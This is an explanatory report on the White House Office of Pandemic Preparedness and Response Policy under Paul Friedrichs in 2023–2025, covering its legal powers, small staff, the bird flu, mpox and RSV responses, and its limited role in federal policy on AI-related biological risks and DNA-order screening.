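# The White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy under Paul Friedrichs, 2023–2025

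## What is the office, and why was Paul Friedrichs chosen to start it?

The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) is a small policy office in the Executive Office of the President, the group of staffs that work directly for the president. It advises the president on pandemics and other biological threats and tries to get the federal agencies that deal with them to follow one plan. Congress created OPPR in December 2022 through the PREVENT Pandemics Act, and the Biden administration opened it in the summer of 2023. Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force major general, was its first director and served until the administration changed in January 2025.

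### A new coordinator for every outbreak

For decades, presidents responded to outbreaks by bringing someone new into the White House. *Pandemic response gets a permanent new home at the White House*, a STAT News report excerpted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, describes a "rotating cast of public health czars" for AIDS, Ebola, bird flu, mpox and Covid-19. Some presidents also kept standing posts for biodefense, which covers natural, accidental and deliberate biological threats. But no statute required such posts, as Kavya Sekar (2023) notes in *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)*, a Congressional Research Service guide to the law. Presidents created them at their own discretion and could close them whenever they chose.

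The president's National Security Council (NSC) had a Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense from 2016 to 2018, according to Courthouse News, and its closure became notorious. Tim Ziemer, who ran global health security at the NSC, left on May 8, 2018, the same week that the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared a new Ebola outbreak. An NSC spokesperson attributed his departure to a reorganization. Beth Cameron, who had been a senior director for global health security under the previous administration, warned that it was now unclear who in the White House would be in charge in a pandemic, Shawna Williams reported in The Scientist. Trump administration officials said that the directorate's staff had moved into another office. Biden attacked the decision in the 2020 campaign, and critics argued that the old structure could have helped against COVID-19. That claim can't be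 tested, but the closure gave Congress a vivid example of how easily an arrangement made by a president could disappear.

The agencies below the White House also had trouble coordinating. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) leads the medical side of federal emergencies. Within HHS, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response both have large roles, and Sekar recorded uncertainty during the pandemic about which of them was responsible for what. James Lawler, a biosecurity expert at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, named other agencies involved in an interview with Gregory Laub, in *A White House Pandemic Office Is Being Sidelined. Here's Why That Matters*. The National Institutes of Health fund early research on drugs and vaccines, the Federal Emergency Management Agency helps coordinate national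 responses, the Pentagon runs its own biological research, and the State Department helps evacuate infected Americans from abroad. Lawler's case for a White House office is the same as the case for the NSC, that somebody has to broker between departments and turn what they know into choices a president can make. In NOTUS's July 2026 report *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, a former government official said that agencies sometimes cannot coordinate alone and "somebody needs to break the tie".

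Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, wrote the bill that created the office. The Senate health committee passed a version in March 2022, which by the committee's count drew on 41 other bills and the ideas of 35 senators. The bill became law on December 29, 2022, as part of a government funding package.

### What the law gives the director

The provisions on OPPR are now section 300hh-3 of title 42 in the U.S. Code, under *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*. The president appoints the director. The section contains no requirement for Senate confirmation, although the same act introduced one for the head of the CDC from January 2025. The president may add up to two associate directors, and the director may hire up to 25 employees. The director may also use consultants and borrow staff from other agencies, if the head of the lending agency agrees.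 (How many people the office really had is a separate matter, and the number was lower.)

By law, the director's primary function is to give advice on preparing for and responding to biological threats, and to support coordination across the government. The director is the president's principal adviser on pandemic policy, gives agencies "strategic direction", helps clarify who is responsible for what, and oversees coordination on medical supplies and medical countermeasures, which are the vaccines, treatments and tests used against a health threat. The director also oversees drills and after-action reports, the reviews that agencies write after an exercise or outbreak. Congress requires the director to ensure that agencies carry out the findings of those reports as far as feasible, a duty that earlier coordinators did not have in statute.

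The director leads a standing interdepartmental working group, with members from HHS, Homeland Security, Defense, the White House budget office and other agencies, which must meet regularly to evaluate biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and make recommendations to agency heads. The director also co-chairs the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise, the federal body that plans countermeasures. The law is inconsistent about the other co-chair, who is the HHS secretary in the section on OPPR but the assistant secretary for preparedness in the section of the U.S. Code that sets up the enterprise. When the government starts responding to a biological threat that may endanger national security, the director has ten days to appoint an industry liaison. By day 20 of the response, the liaison must identify the affected industries and draw up a plan for keeping in touch with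 them.

The law gave the director a year from its passage, until the end of December 2023, to review federal strategies and past after-action reports for gaps. A report on the findings was due to the president and two congressional committees six months later, and another every two years after that. Within the office's first year of operation, the director also had to produce an outlook on the threats of the next five years, and must revise it at least every five years. The White House later described the outlook as a report to Congress, but under the statute it goes to the president and, as far as practicable, to the public.

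### What the director could not do

The rest of the statute does not give the director the command that "strategic direction" suggests. It "authorizes" agencies to give the director information but does not order them to. The director must act consistently with the National Response Framework, the federal plan under which HHS leads on health emergencies, and the HHS secretary kept the power to declare a public health emergency. The section does not let the director overrule a department, buy vaccines or move another agency's money.

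The PREVENT Pandemics Act also provided no money. It is an authorizing law, Sekar explained, which permits programs but leaves Congress to fund them separately. In August 2023 it was unclear whether the new programs would get any funds. The director's influence on the budget was indirect. As other officials drew up the president's spending proposals, the office was to work with them on the problems raised in its outlook.

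So a director's influence depended heavily on the president. An agency head who disagreed with OPPR had the budget, staff and legal powers, while OPPR had access to the president and a place in the relevant meetings. That access could give the director a lot of influence under a president who cared about pandemics, but the statute provided little other power if the president did not.

### The launch in July 2023

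As late as April 2023, when the COVID-19 response coordinator Ashish Jha was preparing to leave, it was unclear who would run the office or when it would open, The Hill reported. The White House announced both on Friday, July 21, about half a year after the law passed, as STAT noted in a summary carried by KFF Health News' *White House Opens Permanent Pandemic Preparedness Office* (2023). Friedrichs was to start on August 7. By then, more than seven months had passed of the year that Congress had allowed for the first review.

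The timing also had a political context. The COVID-19 public health emergency had ended in May, Jha's departure had been public since June, and Biden had declared the pandemic over the previous September, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. Lawler, who thinks the Trump administration is hostile to public health work, is nearly as critical of the Biden White House. He thinks it was also "done with pandemics" and that this was a political decision. That is one expert's judgment of motive, but the dates are consistent with an administration winding down its COVID-19 response as it opened the new office.

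In the launch fact sheet, the White House's *Major General (ret) Paul Friedrichs Will Serve as the Inaugural Director*, the administration said that OPPR would take over the duties of the White House COVID-19 and mpox teams. It then set the office three tasks:

- coordinate the domestic response to health threats with pandemic potential and strengthen preparedness at home, including work on COVID-19, mpox, polio, avian and human influenza, and RSV, a common respiratory virus;
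- drive federal science and technology efforts on pandemic preparedness, above all the development, manufacture and purchase of the next generation of countermeasures;
- write the reports that the law requires.

The first task is narrower than the statute, which is not limited to domestic threats. But the fact sheet is broader in that OPPR's role includes "implementing" actions as well as coordinating them, although the law gave it few means to implement anything.

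### Friedrichs' career and the reaction to the choice

Friedrichs served in the military for 37 years before taking the job. He received his commission through the Reserve Officer Training Corps at Tulane University in 1986 and his medical degree from the military's medical school, the Uniformed Services University, in 1990. According to Boston University's *Paul Friedrichs, MD*, a biography from his time at OPPR, he treated patients in combat and in Antarctica, commanded several medical units and led the Pentagon's global system for evacuating patients.

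Friedrichs's last military post was Joint Staff Surgeon, the medical adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In that role he also advised the Pentagon's COVID-19 task force and represented the United States on NATO's committee of military medical chiefs, where his work included medical support for the Ukrainian military. He then moved to the NSC as senior director for global health security and biodefense. According to Courthouse News, he had been advising there for about a month when Biden picked him for OPPR.

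The White House said it chose Friedrichs for his "unparalleled experience." It did not say which part of that experience counted most, but his background clearly fit the job described in the statute. He had spent much of his career on logistics and on getting separate organizations to act together, which is most of what the director does. He knew the Pentagon, which has one of the largest roles in biodefense, and he already worked in the White House. He had less experience in civilian public health, gained mainly by working with other agencies on disaster and outbreak responses.

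Murray welcomed the launch, but her statement was about her law being put into action and had little to do with Friedrichs himself. An unsigned newsletter item, *White House launches Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, reported that unnamed public health experts thought him well placed to succeed. The objection to a military director came from vaccine opponents. Prophecy Update's *‘Health Program or Military Program’?* (2023), a blog repost of an article from the anti-vaccine group Children's Health Defense, presented Friedrichs as a combat surgeon who had strongly supported COVID-19 vaccine mandates. Its headline raises a fair question about putting a general in charge of civilian health policy, but the source is a poor guide to the answer. Neither this complaint nor the anonymous praise is much evidence of how he would do the job.

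### OPPR, the NSC team and the science office

Friedrichs did not keep his NSC post. The July 2023 fact sheet describes him as the current senior director because he had not yet moved. The Boston University biography puts the NSC job in the past, and a later biography from CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also places it before his OPPR job. The roles can be confusing partly because the law makes the OPPR director a member of the National Security Council, but that seat is separate from the job of running the council's health security staff.

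That staff continued to work alongside OPPR. Stephanie Psaki, the staff's deputy senior director, managed seven directors day to day, according to her curriculum vitae (Psaki, 2025). In February 2024 Biden also made her the first U.S. Coordinator for Global Health Security, another role that Congress had created after COVID-19. Her work was international and covered a new global health security strategy, negotiations on international health rules and a pandemic agreement, and the American response to outbreaks abroad.

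Psaki distinguished her team's work from OPPR's in an interview with Burr, who had by then left the Senate, and former CDC director Julie Gerberding for CSIS's *The New Global Health Security Strategy* (2024). She described the strategy's partnerships with 50 countries as her team's concern and referred to OPPR's work on "the capacity at home" to respond to an outbreak. When Burr pressed her on drug manufacturing and China, she said that keeping American factories ready between pandemics touched on the work of her OPPR colleagues.

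In practice, the two teams could divide the response to a single disease, with one working abroad and the other in the United States. Psaki lists among her team's work the response to clade I mpox, a more severe form of the virus, in Eastern and Central Africa and to Marburg virus in Rwanda. Friedrichs' deputy, Nikki Romanik, wrote in Think Global Health that OPPR led the domestic responses to both diseases and to avian influenza. Both women were describing their own record, but their accounts are consistent, and neither claims the other team's work.

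OPPR generally worked at home and the NSC abroad, but their roles overlapped, particularly in biodefense. The NSC team had "biodefense" in its title, while the law gave OPPR's director a leading role, in consultation with HHS, on the National Biodefense Strategy, which covers deliberate attacks as well as natural outbreaks. The White House described OPPR on its web page as coordinating against "domestic and global" threats. Romanik also credits the office with founding the Bio-5 Alliance, an international partnership with allies and industry on drug supply chains.

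The third White House body in the field was the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which wrote most of the federal rules on risky biological research and on orders of synthetic DNA. The statute requires OPPR's director to consult the head of OSTP on research and emerging technologies, but it leaves the rule-writing with OSTP. This arrangement continued after the Biden administration, when Trump's 2025 order on gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful, gave OSTP the job of revising the guidelines. OPPR still contributed to such policy under Biden, and several former officials told NOTUS that it had played an important part in finishing and releasing policy on biological threats.

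## What did the office do under Friedrichs, and with how many people?

OPPR was never large, and nearly everyone who worked there was on another agency's payroll. Friedrichs' deputy director and chief of staff was Nikki Romanik, who has a medical degree and had worked at the CDC and on the White House mpox team. In her curriculum vitae, Romanik (2025) writes that she set up the office's structure, led the hiring and managed the team. When she and Friedrichs visited the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) four months after the launch, UNMC reported that the office was still "staffing up".

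Accounts of the office's size at full strength differ. Romanik wrote in Think Global Health of "more than 20 experts". CNN's Goodman, in *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*, gave a figure of about 20 in March 2025. NOTUS put the peak at 15 employees, in 2024. None of the three explains who was counted. They may be describing different months, or the higher figures may include consultants and part-time advisers. The figure of 15 can't be a count of people on OPPR's own payroll, because the office had money for only one.

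### A quarter of a million dollars and borrowed staff

The law creating OPPR provided no money, and the president's budget for fiscal 2024 went to Congress too soon afterwards to include any, according to the Executive Office of the President's *Congressional Budget Submission Fiscal Year 2025*. The White House instead moved $250,000 to OPPR from an account for unanticipated needs. The office spent $37,000 of this in fiscal 2023, which ended less than two months after Friedrichs started, and planned to spend the other $213,000 in fiscal 2024. The money covered one full-time post.

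Goodman reported that everyone else was on loan from agencies that had agreed to keep paying their salaries. This gave Friedrichs people who knew the agencies from the inside, but the agencies he was supposed to coordinate were also paying for most of his office and could presumably have withdrawn that support.

For fiscal 2025 the administration asked for $6.2 million and 27 positions, which would have made OPPR about as large as the Council of Economic Advisers and brought it close to its legal staff limit. Friedrichs told Goodman that doing everything the law assigned would cost about $6.8 million. Congress never appropriated that sum, though it eventually added money to the overall budget of the Executive Office of the President without setting any aside for OPPR.

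### Bird flu in dairy cattle

In *Prepared Statement of Dr. (Maj Gen, Ret.) Paul Friedrichs* (2024), Friedrichs told a House subcommittee on March 6, 2024 that the office was working on lessons from COVID-19, updates to federal response plans and advice about spending. He said at the hearing that the office's main purpose was to bring the agencies together and turn their ideas into one plan, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2024). Brad Wenstrup, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, wanted to be sure that this would not just add bureaucracy, according to the Oversight Committee's *Wenstrup Opens Hearing on White House's Role in Pandemic Preparedness and Response*.

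In late March 2024, veterinary researchers identified H5N1 bird flu in American dairy cattle. Coordination groups began meeting within 24 hours of the first confirmed case, according to the White House's closing account of its pandemic work, a roadmap published in January 2025. Friedrichs hosted calls with the CDC, the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the National Institutes of Health and two other parts of HHS. These were daily at first, then three times a week, and weekly by the end of the administration. Goodman writes that OPPR had also assembled specialists in supply chains, public messaging and vaccines who could act quickly if the virus began to spread easily between people.

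The agencies did the rest. According to the White House roadmap:

- USDA ordered tests in April 2024 for lactating cows moving between states, and it and its partner laboratories had run over 110,000 tests on dairy cattle by the end of the year. It also paid farmers for lost milk and for protective measures.
- The CDC confirmed human cases and, with USDA, watched the virus for dangerous mutations.
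- The FDA and USDA checked that pasteurization still made milk safe.
- HHS supplied protective equipment from the national stockpile, and the government had nearly 5 million doses of human vaccine ready.

The roadmap's bird flu chapter does not name OPPR. The omission fits Friedrichs' description of the work as "very much behind the scenes", but it makes the office's contribution hard to measure.

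According to the roadmap, the whole administration had spent nearly $2.8 billion on bird flu since 2022, two years before the virus reached cattle and a year before OPPR opened. Goodman, summarizing Friedrichs, reports that the office itself "spent $2.8 billion" on payments to dairy farmers, milk testing and other efforts. This widely repeated figure overstates the office's spending, because OPPR had only $250,000. Goodman also lists a vaccine contract with Moderna among the office's efforts. OPPR had no power to buy vaccines, so it probably helped arrange the deal.

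### Criticism of the bird flu response

Outside critics thought the government was too slow and too divided. In May 2024, when 36 herds in nine states had confirmed infections, the Office of Senator Gillibrand reminded OPPR in its *Letter to Office of Pandemic Preparedness re Avian Flu and Dairy Cows* (2024) that Congress had given it a critical role, and called for a coordinated effort by the agencies and the White House. By mid-June, 92 herds in 12 states had confirmed infections. Experts complained that efforts to track the virus were weak, and they still had no reliable picture of its spread, according to Axios' *U.S. faces mounting criticism over bird flu response* (2024).

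CSIS's *The United States Needs to Step Up Its Response to Bird Flu* contains the criticism most directly relevant to OPPR. It describes "deep interagency tensions" from the start among the White House, the CDC, USDA and HHS's preparedness agency. Congress had created OPPR to prevent, or at least settle, such tensions.

Officials disputed that the agencies were at odds. NOTUS's *The Biden Administration Promises It's Working Together on the Bird Flu* describes how cabinet members made a point of showing their teamwork after lawmakers raised the issue. A congressman said that a flaw in the CDC's bird flu test "rings of 2020", and the CDC replied that the problem had not harmed the response, KFF Health News reported. Friedrichs defended the calls after leaving office, telling Goodman that they gave everyone "a shared set of facts" and an understanding of why each decision was made.

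He may well be right about the calls, but agencies can share facts and still want different things. USDA did not announce a national milk-testing program until October, more than six months after the first detection in cattle, and by January 2025 only 28 states had joined. The critics have a good case that the response was slow. How much of the delay to blame on OPPR is less clear, since USDA and the states controlled testing on farms and Friedrichs could not overrule them. In KFF Health News' *How America Lost Control of the Bird Flu*, Maria Van Kerkhove of the World Health Organization described the outbreak as "a real fire exercise" that showed what needed improvement.

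The administration also left its successor to decide whether to authorize the stockpiled human bird flu vaccine. In December 2024, with at least 58 human infections in seven states, officials had no plans to authorize it, according to KFF Health News' *White House Defers Decision To Authorize Human Bird Flu Vaccine*.

### Mpox and Marburg virus

Romanik says she led the White House's domestic responses to mpox and Marburg virus, coordinating the agencies daily and setting domestic priorities. The first of two mpox outbreaks, caused by the milder clade II virus, peaked in 2022, and domestic cases had fallen by 90% by that October. OPPR did not exist yet, so the credit belongs to the earlier White House mpox team, on which Romanik served.

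OPPR's own mpox work concerned clade I, which began spreading internationally in 2024. In the United States, according to the White House roadmap, the government updated its recommendations for prevention and treatment, expanded wastewater monitoring and used tests that could distinguish clade I from clade II. It made larger commitments to African countries, of at least $500 million and up to a million vaccine doses.

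The Marburg outbreak in Rwanda began in September 2024 and ended that December. The NSC team handled the work abroad, including the best-known American contribution, which was helping to get experimental vaccine doses to Rwanda within eight days of learning of the outbreak. The roadmap has almost nothing on Marburg preparations inside the United States, so Romanik's account is the main evidence for what OPPR did.

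### The infant RSV shot and the 80% claim

OPPR's work on the supply of nirsevimab, an antibody shot that protects infants against RSV, is documented in more detail. The CDC recommended the shot in August 2023 for babies under eight months old. Supplies soon ran short, and in October the CDC advised clinics to save doses for babies under six months and those at highest risk. Officials pressed the manufacturers for more. In December, the White House (2023) said that 77,000 extra doses had been released in November and another 230,000 were promised for January. By March, the White House (2024) put the total at 307,000, which it attributed both to the administration's urging and to "unprecedented requests" for the shot.

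The readouts refer to "senior Administration officials" without naming OPPR. But Friedrichs told Congress that the makers had sped up deliveries "at our urging", and the White House roadmap lists the episode first among OPPR's recent accomplishments. The roadmap describes the office as working with industry to fix the supply of a new immunization, "reducing infant hospitalizations by more than 80%".

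That figure closely matches how well the shot works in a baby who gets it, but it doesn't describe infant hospitalizations in general. Moline, Tannis and colleagues, in *Early Estimate of Nirsevimab Effectiveness for Prevention of Respiratory Syncytial Virus–Associated Hospitalization*, cite clinical trials in which nirsevimab cut hospitalizations for RSV lung infections by 81%. They then studied 699 infants hospitalized with respiratory illness during the winter of 2023–24. Six of the 407 with RSV had received the shot at least a week before they fell ill, compared with 53 of the 292 without RSV. After adjusting for age, health and other differences, they estimated that the shot was 90% effective. But only 8% of the infants in the study had received it, partly because of the shortages.

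The effect on all infants depends on how many get protection. Friedrichs told Congress in March 2024 that nearly half of American infants were protected, either by nirsevimab or by a new vaccine for pregnant women. If that protection prevented four in five hospitalizations among them, total infant hospitalizations would fall by about 40%.

Later data are in that range. In *Interim Evaluation of Respiratory Syncytial Virus Hospitalization Rates Among Infants*, Patton, Moline and colleagues compared the 2024–25 season with two pre-pandemic seasons. Among infants up to seven months old, RSV hospitalization rates were 43% lower in one surveillance network and 28% lower in the other. The second figure rises to 56% without Houston, where the virus arrived before the products were widely available. Rates rose among older children, most of whom were not eligible for the products, so the products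 may have reduced hospitalizations by more than the raw comparison suggests. Still, even with two products in wide use in 2024–25, no estimate for the whole age group reached 80%.

Neither study can show how many hospitalizations the extra 307,000 doses prevented, or how many of those doses would have arrived without White House pressure. The office probably helped some infants avoid the hospital, but the roadmap seems to present the benefit to each protected baby as a fall in total national hospitalizations.

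### Drug supplies and a map of spending

The Bio-5 partnership brought together the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea to make drug supplies more secure. It focused on active pharmaceutical ingredients, the parts of a medicine that produce its effect, many of which come mainly from China. Officials and companies first met in San Diego in June 2024. The White House's *Readout of Inaugural Meeting of New Supply Chain Coalition* (2024) lists the State and Commerce Departments and several parts of HHS in the American delegation, which was led by senior White House officials.

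The NSC announced the Bio-5 coalition "in partnership with" OPPR, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). Romanik says OPPR founded it, without mentioning the NSC's role. At the first meeting, participants discussed where they could cooperate on regulation, research and other policy. By January 2025 the White House credited OPPR and its partners with a process for quickly finding and fixing supply problems, but it gave no example of a shortage that the process had solved.

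Romanik wrote in Think Global Health that OPPR also led a government-wide effort to map American spending on medical countermeasures. The aim was to find out what the country had, what it lacked and which gaps to fill first. The job suited a coordinating office because no single agency sees the whole portfolio. In his March 2024 testimony, Friedrichs had described a related aim, a better balance between tests, treatments and vaccines and between risky research and proven approaches. Romanik, who was one of the office's two leaders, says the map helped shift federal research toward threats such as bird flu, but she does not say which programs changed.

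### The incident playbook

Much of the office's effort went into a guide for future emergencies, which a NOTUS report describes as a large part of its job. The playbook runs to nearly 300 pages and covers natural, accidental and deliberate threats. It is an internal document, but the White House roadmap outlines its three steps:

1. Within 24 hours of notification of a serious biological threat, the NSC convenes the departments and agencies to assess it.
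2. If the threat poses a significant risk to the United States, the agencies set up an Incident Response Coordination Structure within 24 to 48 hours. The playbook already assigns the leading and supporting roles.
3. The agencies carry out the response. The new structure coordinates them, the White House provides leadership, and detailed annexes cover problems that often come up.

The second step is probably the most useful, because it settles who leads before an emergency begins. The outline is unclear about whether the 24 to 48 hours start at the first notification or at the end of the assessment. It also assigns the NSC, rather than OPPR, to call the first meeting, even though OPPR had done much work on the plan.

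The administration said it had practiced the three steps "numerous times", including in the weeks before it left office, and that every department and agency had the final version. It did not publish the results of those exercises, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies met the deadlines.

### The reports that Congress required

The office's first report on lessons from past outbreaks was due by mid-2024. That March, Friedrichs testified that his team was still collecting and reviewing findings from agencies, companies and state and local governments. He said the report would describe the main problems, recommend solutions and identify obstacles that might need action by Congress.

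It is unclear whether Congress ever received the lessons-learned report. The White House roadmap lists five recent accomplishments for OPPR, including work on vaccination in nursing homes and outreach to underserved communities. The list does not include the report or the required five-year outlook on biological threats. The roadmap mostly describes the administration's successes, so it is no substitute. Friedrichs did testify to Congress, and Murray told Goodman that she had met with him regularly about bird flu and other outbreaks.

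## What part did the office play in policy on biological risks from AI?

OPPR had a small formal role. In his directives on AI, President Biden named its director as a recipient of two sets of findings and assigned the office and two other bodies to write guidance on research done by computer. OSTP wrote the rules on synthetic DNA orders, and other agencies were to test the AI models.

One concern was that a chatbot might help someone without scientific training misuse biology by supplying knowledge they lacked. Another was that a biological design tool, which is an AI model trained on biological data, might produce a harmful genetic sequence that differs from known ones, so that a DNA company checking its orders would miss it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the capacity to develop new deadly pathogens as "theoretical".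 After the change of president, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make pathogens.

### The issue reaches the White House

In April 2023, before OPPR opened, the biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande briefed White House officials on how AI could help people make dangerous viruses, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). Because Casagrande was an expert, the briefing could show what a chatbot could tell a user, but not whether a novice could have acted on it.

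On October 30, 2023, twelve weeks after Friedrichs started, Biden signed his main order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, usually known as Executive Order 14110. Among several provisions on biology, it directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models, including the results of any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to acquire. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

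The order's section on biological and other weapons gave out these tasks:

- The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop such weapons. It also had to recommend to the president how to regulate or oversee the models.
- The Defense Department had 120 days to hire the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for a study of how AI could raise or lower biological risks. The study was also to cover the danger of training models on the government's own pathogen data.
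- OSTP had 180 days to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to start work with the industry on technical specifications.
- Once the framework was out, Homeland Security had another 180 days to design stress tests of the screening systems, and then had to report on the results every year.

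The section names OPPR's director twice, each time as a recipient of a document. The National Academies study was to go to the director, the defense secretary, the national security adviser and two other officials. The yearly report on the stress tests was to go to the director, the national security adviser and the head of OSTP. The director had no duty to act on either. Friedrichs may never have seen a stress-test report, because Homeland Security's deadline for designing the tests fell in late October 2024 and President Trump revoked the order the following January.

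Biden also set up a White House AI Council to coordinate work under the order. Besides the chair, he named 28 officials to it, including the heads of OSTP and the Small Business Administration but not the director of OPPR, though the chair could invite others.

This is probably partly because OPPR was new and small. It was still hiring in October 2023, and testing AI models takes laboratories and technical staff that a small policy office does not have.

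### The 2024 rules on DNA orders and pathogen research

OSTP released its framework on April 29, 2024, the first working day after the deadline. In its announcement of the new rules, *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), OSTP presented screening as a targeted way to limit the misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology. The reasoning is that a harmful design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, and many laboratories buy their DNA from outside companies.

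The framework recommended that those companies screen purchases but placed no requirements on them. Federal research agencies were then to require their grantees to buy only from companies that followed it. The same condition applied to benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page from ASPR, HHS's preparedness agency.

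Under revisions that OSTP made in September 2024, a responsible person at each supplier had to sign a statement that the company complied and update it by January 1 every year. The company had to assess the identity of every customer. If an order contained a "sequence of concern", meaning one linked to a dangerous organism or toxin, the company also had to verify that the customer was legitimate, unless the sequence posed no known risk.

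The revisions gave researchers a grace period until April 26, 2025, according to *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, a guide for buyers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Friedrichs had left office three months earlier.

The administration's other major biosecurity rule of 2024 covered laboratory research that could be misused to cause harm ("dual use research of concern") and pathogens altered in ways that could make them more likely to cause a pandemic. Former officials' general praise for OPPR's policy work does not show what the office contributed to this rule or to the screening framework.

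### OPPR's task on computer-based research

In October 2024, Biden addressed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to the OPPR director, among other officials. In section 3.3(g)(v), he directed OPPR, OSTP and the NSC staff to develop guidance to promote the benefits and reduce the risks of in silico biological and chemical research, which is done by computer, including with AI models. The three offices were to draw on the 2024 policy on pathogen research, consult agencies and outsiders as appropriate, and finish within 540 days, by April 17, 2026.

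This is the only item that names OPPR in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024), which goes through the memorandum agency by agency. The other dated tasks on biology went elsewhere:

| Task | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Seek voluntary tests of at least two leading AI models before release, including for help with biological weapons | AI Safety Institute, part of NIST | April 22, 2025 |
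| Issue guidance for AI developers on measuring and managing such risks | AI Safety Institute | April 22, 2025 |
| Bring researchers and journals together on voluntary standards for publishing computational models and data open to misuse | National Science Foundation, with others | April 22, 2025 |
| Plan classified tests of whether AI models could contribute to biological and chemical threats | Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | May 22, 2025 |
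| Support the use of AI to improve biosecurity, including tools to screen DNA orders and in silico research | Defense, HHS, Energy, Homeland Security, National Science Foundation and others | June 21, 2025 |
| Set up a pilot project able to run classified tests | Energy | July 21, 2025 |
| Write guidance on in silico research | OSTP, NSC staff and OPPR | April 17, 2026 |

All of these deadlines fell after Biden's term ended, and OPPR's was twice as long as the next longest. Biden signed the memorandum less than two weeks before the 2024 election. Friedrichs had 88 days left to work on the guidance and little reason to put it ahead of bird flu.

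The AI Safety Institute was to report its findings on AI models to the president through the national security adviser. It would share them with other agencies "as appropriate", which could have included OPPR but did not have to. The memorandum also said the departments should use AI to develop medical countermeasures, one of OPPR's main concerns, but it did not mention the office in that passage.

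Still, it made sense to give OPPR the in silico task. The tests concerned the most capable AI models, and the unclassified tests depended on the cooperation of the companies that built them. The guidance would have been for scientists, some of whom use smaller, more specialized tools and many of whom are looking for vaccines and drugs. Writing it would have meant weighing the value of that work against its dangers, and an office responsible for countermeasures had reason to care about both. But the guidance would have had no legal force of its own, and OPPR would have had to agree on it with two larger and older staffs.

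The administration's January 2025 roadmap mentions AI only as an aid to developing countermeasures, so it does not show how far the guidance had progressed. The order and the memorandum record only assignments, not how much Friedrichs and his staff worked on AI from day to day.

### What happened to the memorandum and the guidance

Biden's memorandum stayed in effect more than a year longer than the executive order. On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance" and is mainly about getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

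That was seven weeks after the deadline for the in silico guidance. OPPR had lost most of its staff by then, and it is unclear whether the three offices ever issued the guidance. If they did, the rescission may well have covered it, although "associated guidance" could refer mainly to the rules for military and intelligence uses of AI. The published text of NSPM-11 contains no task on biology, and Trump did not address it to OPPR's director. A classified annex was to follow within 90 days, so the public text may not be the whole policy.

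### The July 2026 policy on risky research

OPPR was supposed to help work out how the government should treat biological research done on computers, and the question came up again in the replacement for the 2024 research policy. Trump's May 2025 order on gain-of-function research, Executive Order 14292, gave OSTP a deadline for the replacement, but OSTP missed it. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor for the National Institutes of Health, told Reason (2025) that the White House had no practical reason for being late.

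OSTP approved the new policy on July 20, 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, and the administration released it eight days later. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the earlier rules relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, while the new ones are based on the possible consequences of the research.

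The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways and could have serious consequences for society. An independent body must review projects that might qualify as such research before an agency can fund them. The policy also bans funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, or by foreign institutions and individuals of concern.

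These limits mostly do not apply to purely computational research. Scientists may build models and software, and even use them to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves one of those countries, institutions or people. The restrictions apply when a research proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent that resulted from the computational work.

This is fairly easy to apply, and it spares a great deal of ordinary drug and vaccine research from review. But designs and software can be copied, so someone who has no federal grant and never submits a proposal could use a model that a grantee has published. Biden's memorandum had tried to address that risk by asking the National Science Foundation to work on voluntary publishing standards, but Trump rescinded it seven weeks before the new policy came out.

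The policy leaves further work on AI to OSTP, which must convene a group of agencies to monitor advances involving both AI and biology. The provision does not name the members, so OPPR could be one. OPPR has no stated role in the fast-track reviews for research needed in a declared public health emergency, for which agency heads are to consult the director of OSTP and the national security adviser. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write their own instructions for carrying out the policy.

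### The November 2026 policy on DNA orders

Executive Order 14292 also required a replacement for the 2024 screening framework. Trump signed the order nine days after the framework's rules for buyers were due to take effect. The new policy came out on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the policy was 15 months late. The organization wants Congress to go further, but it calls the new system workable.

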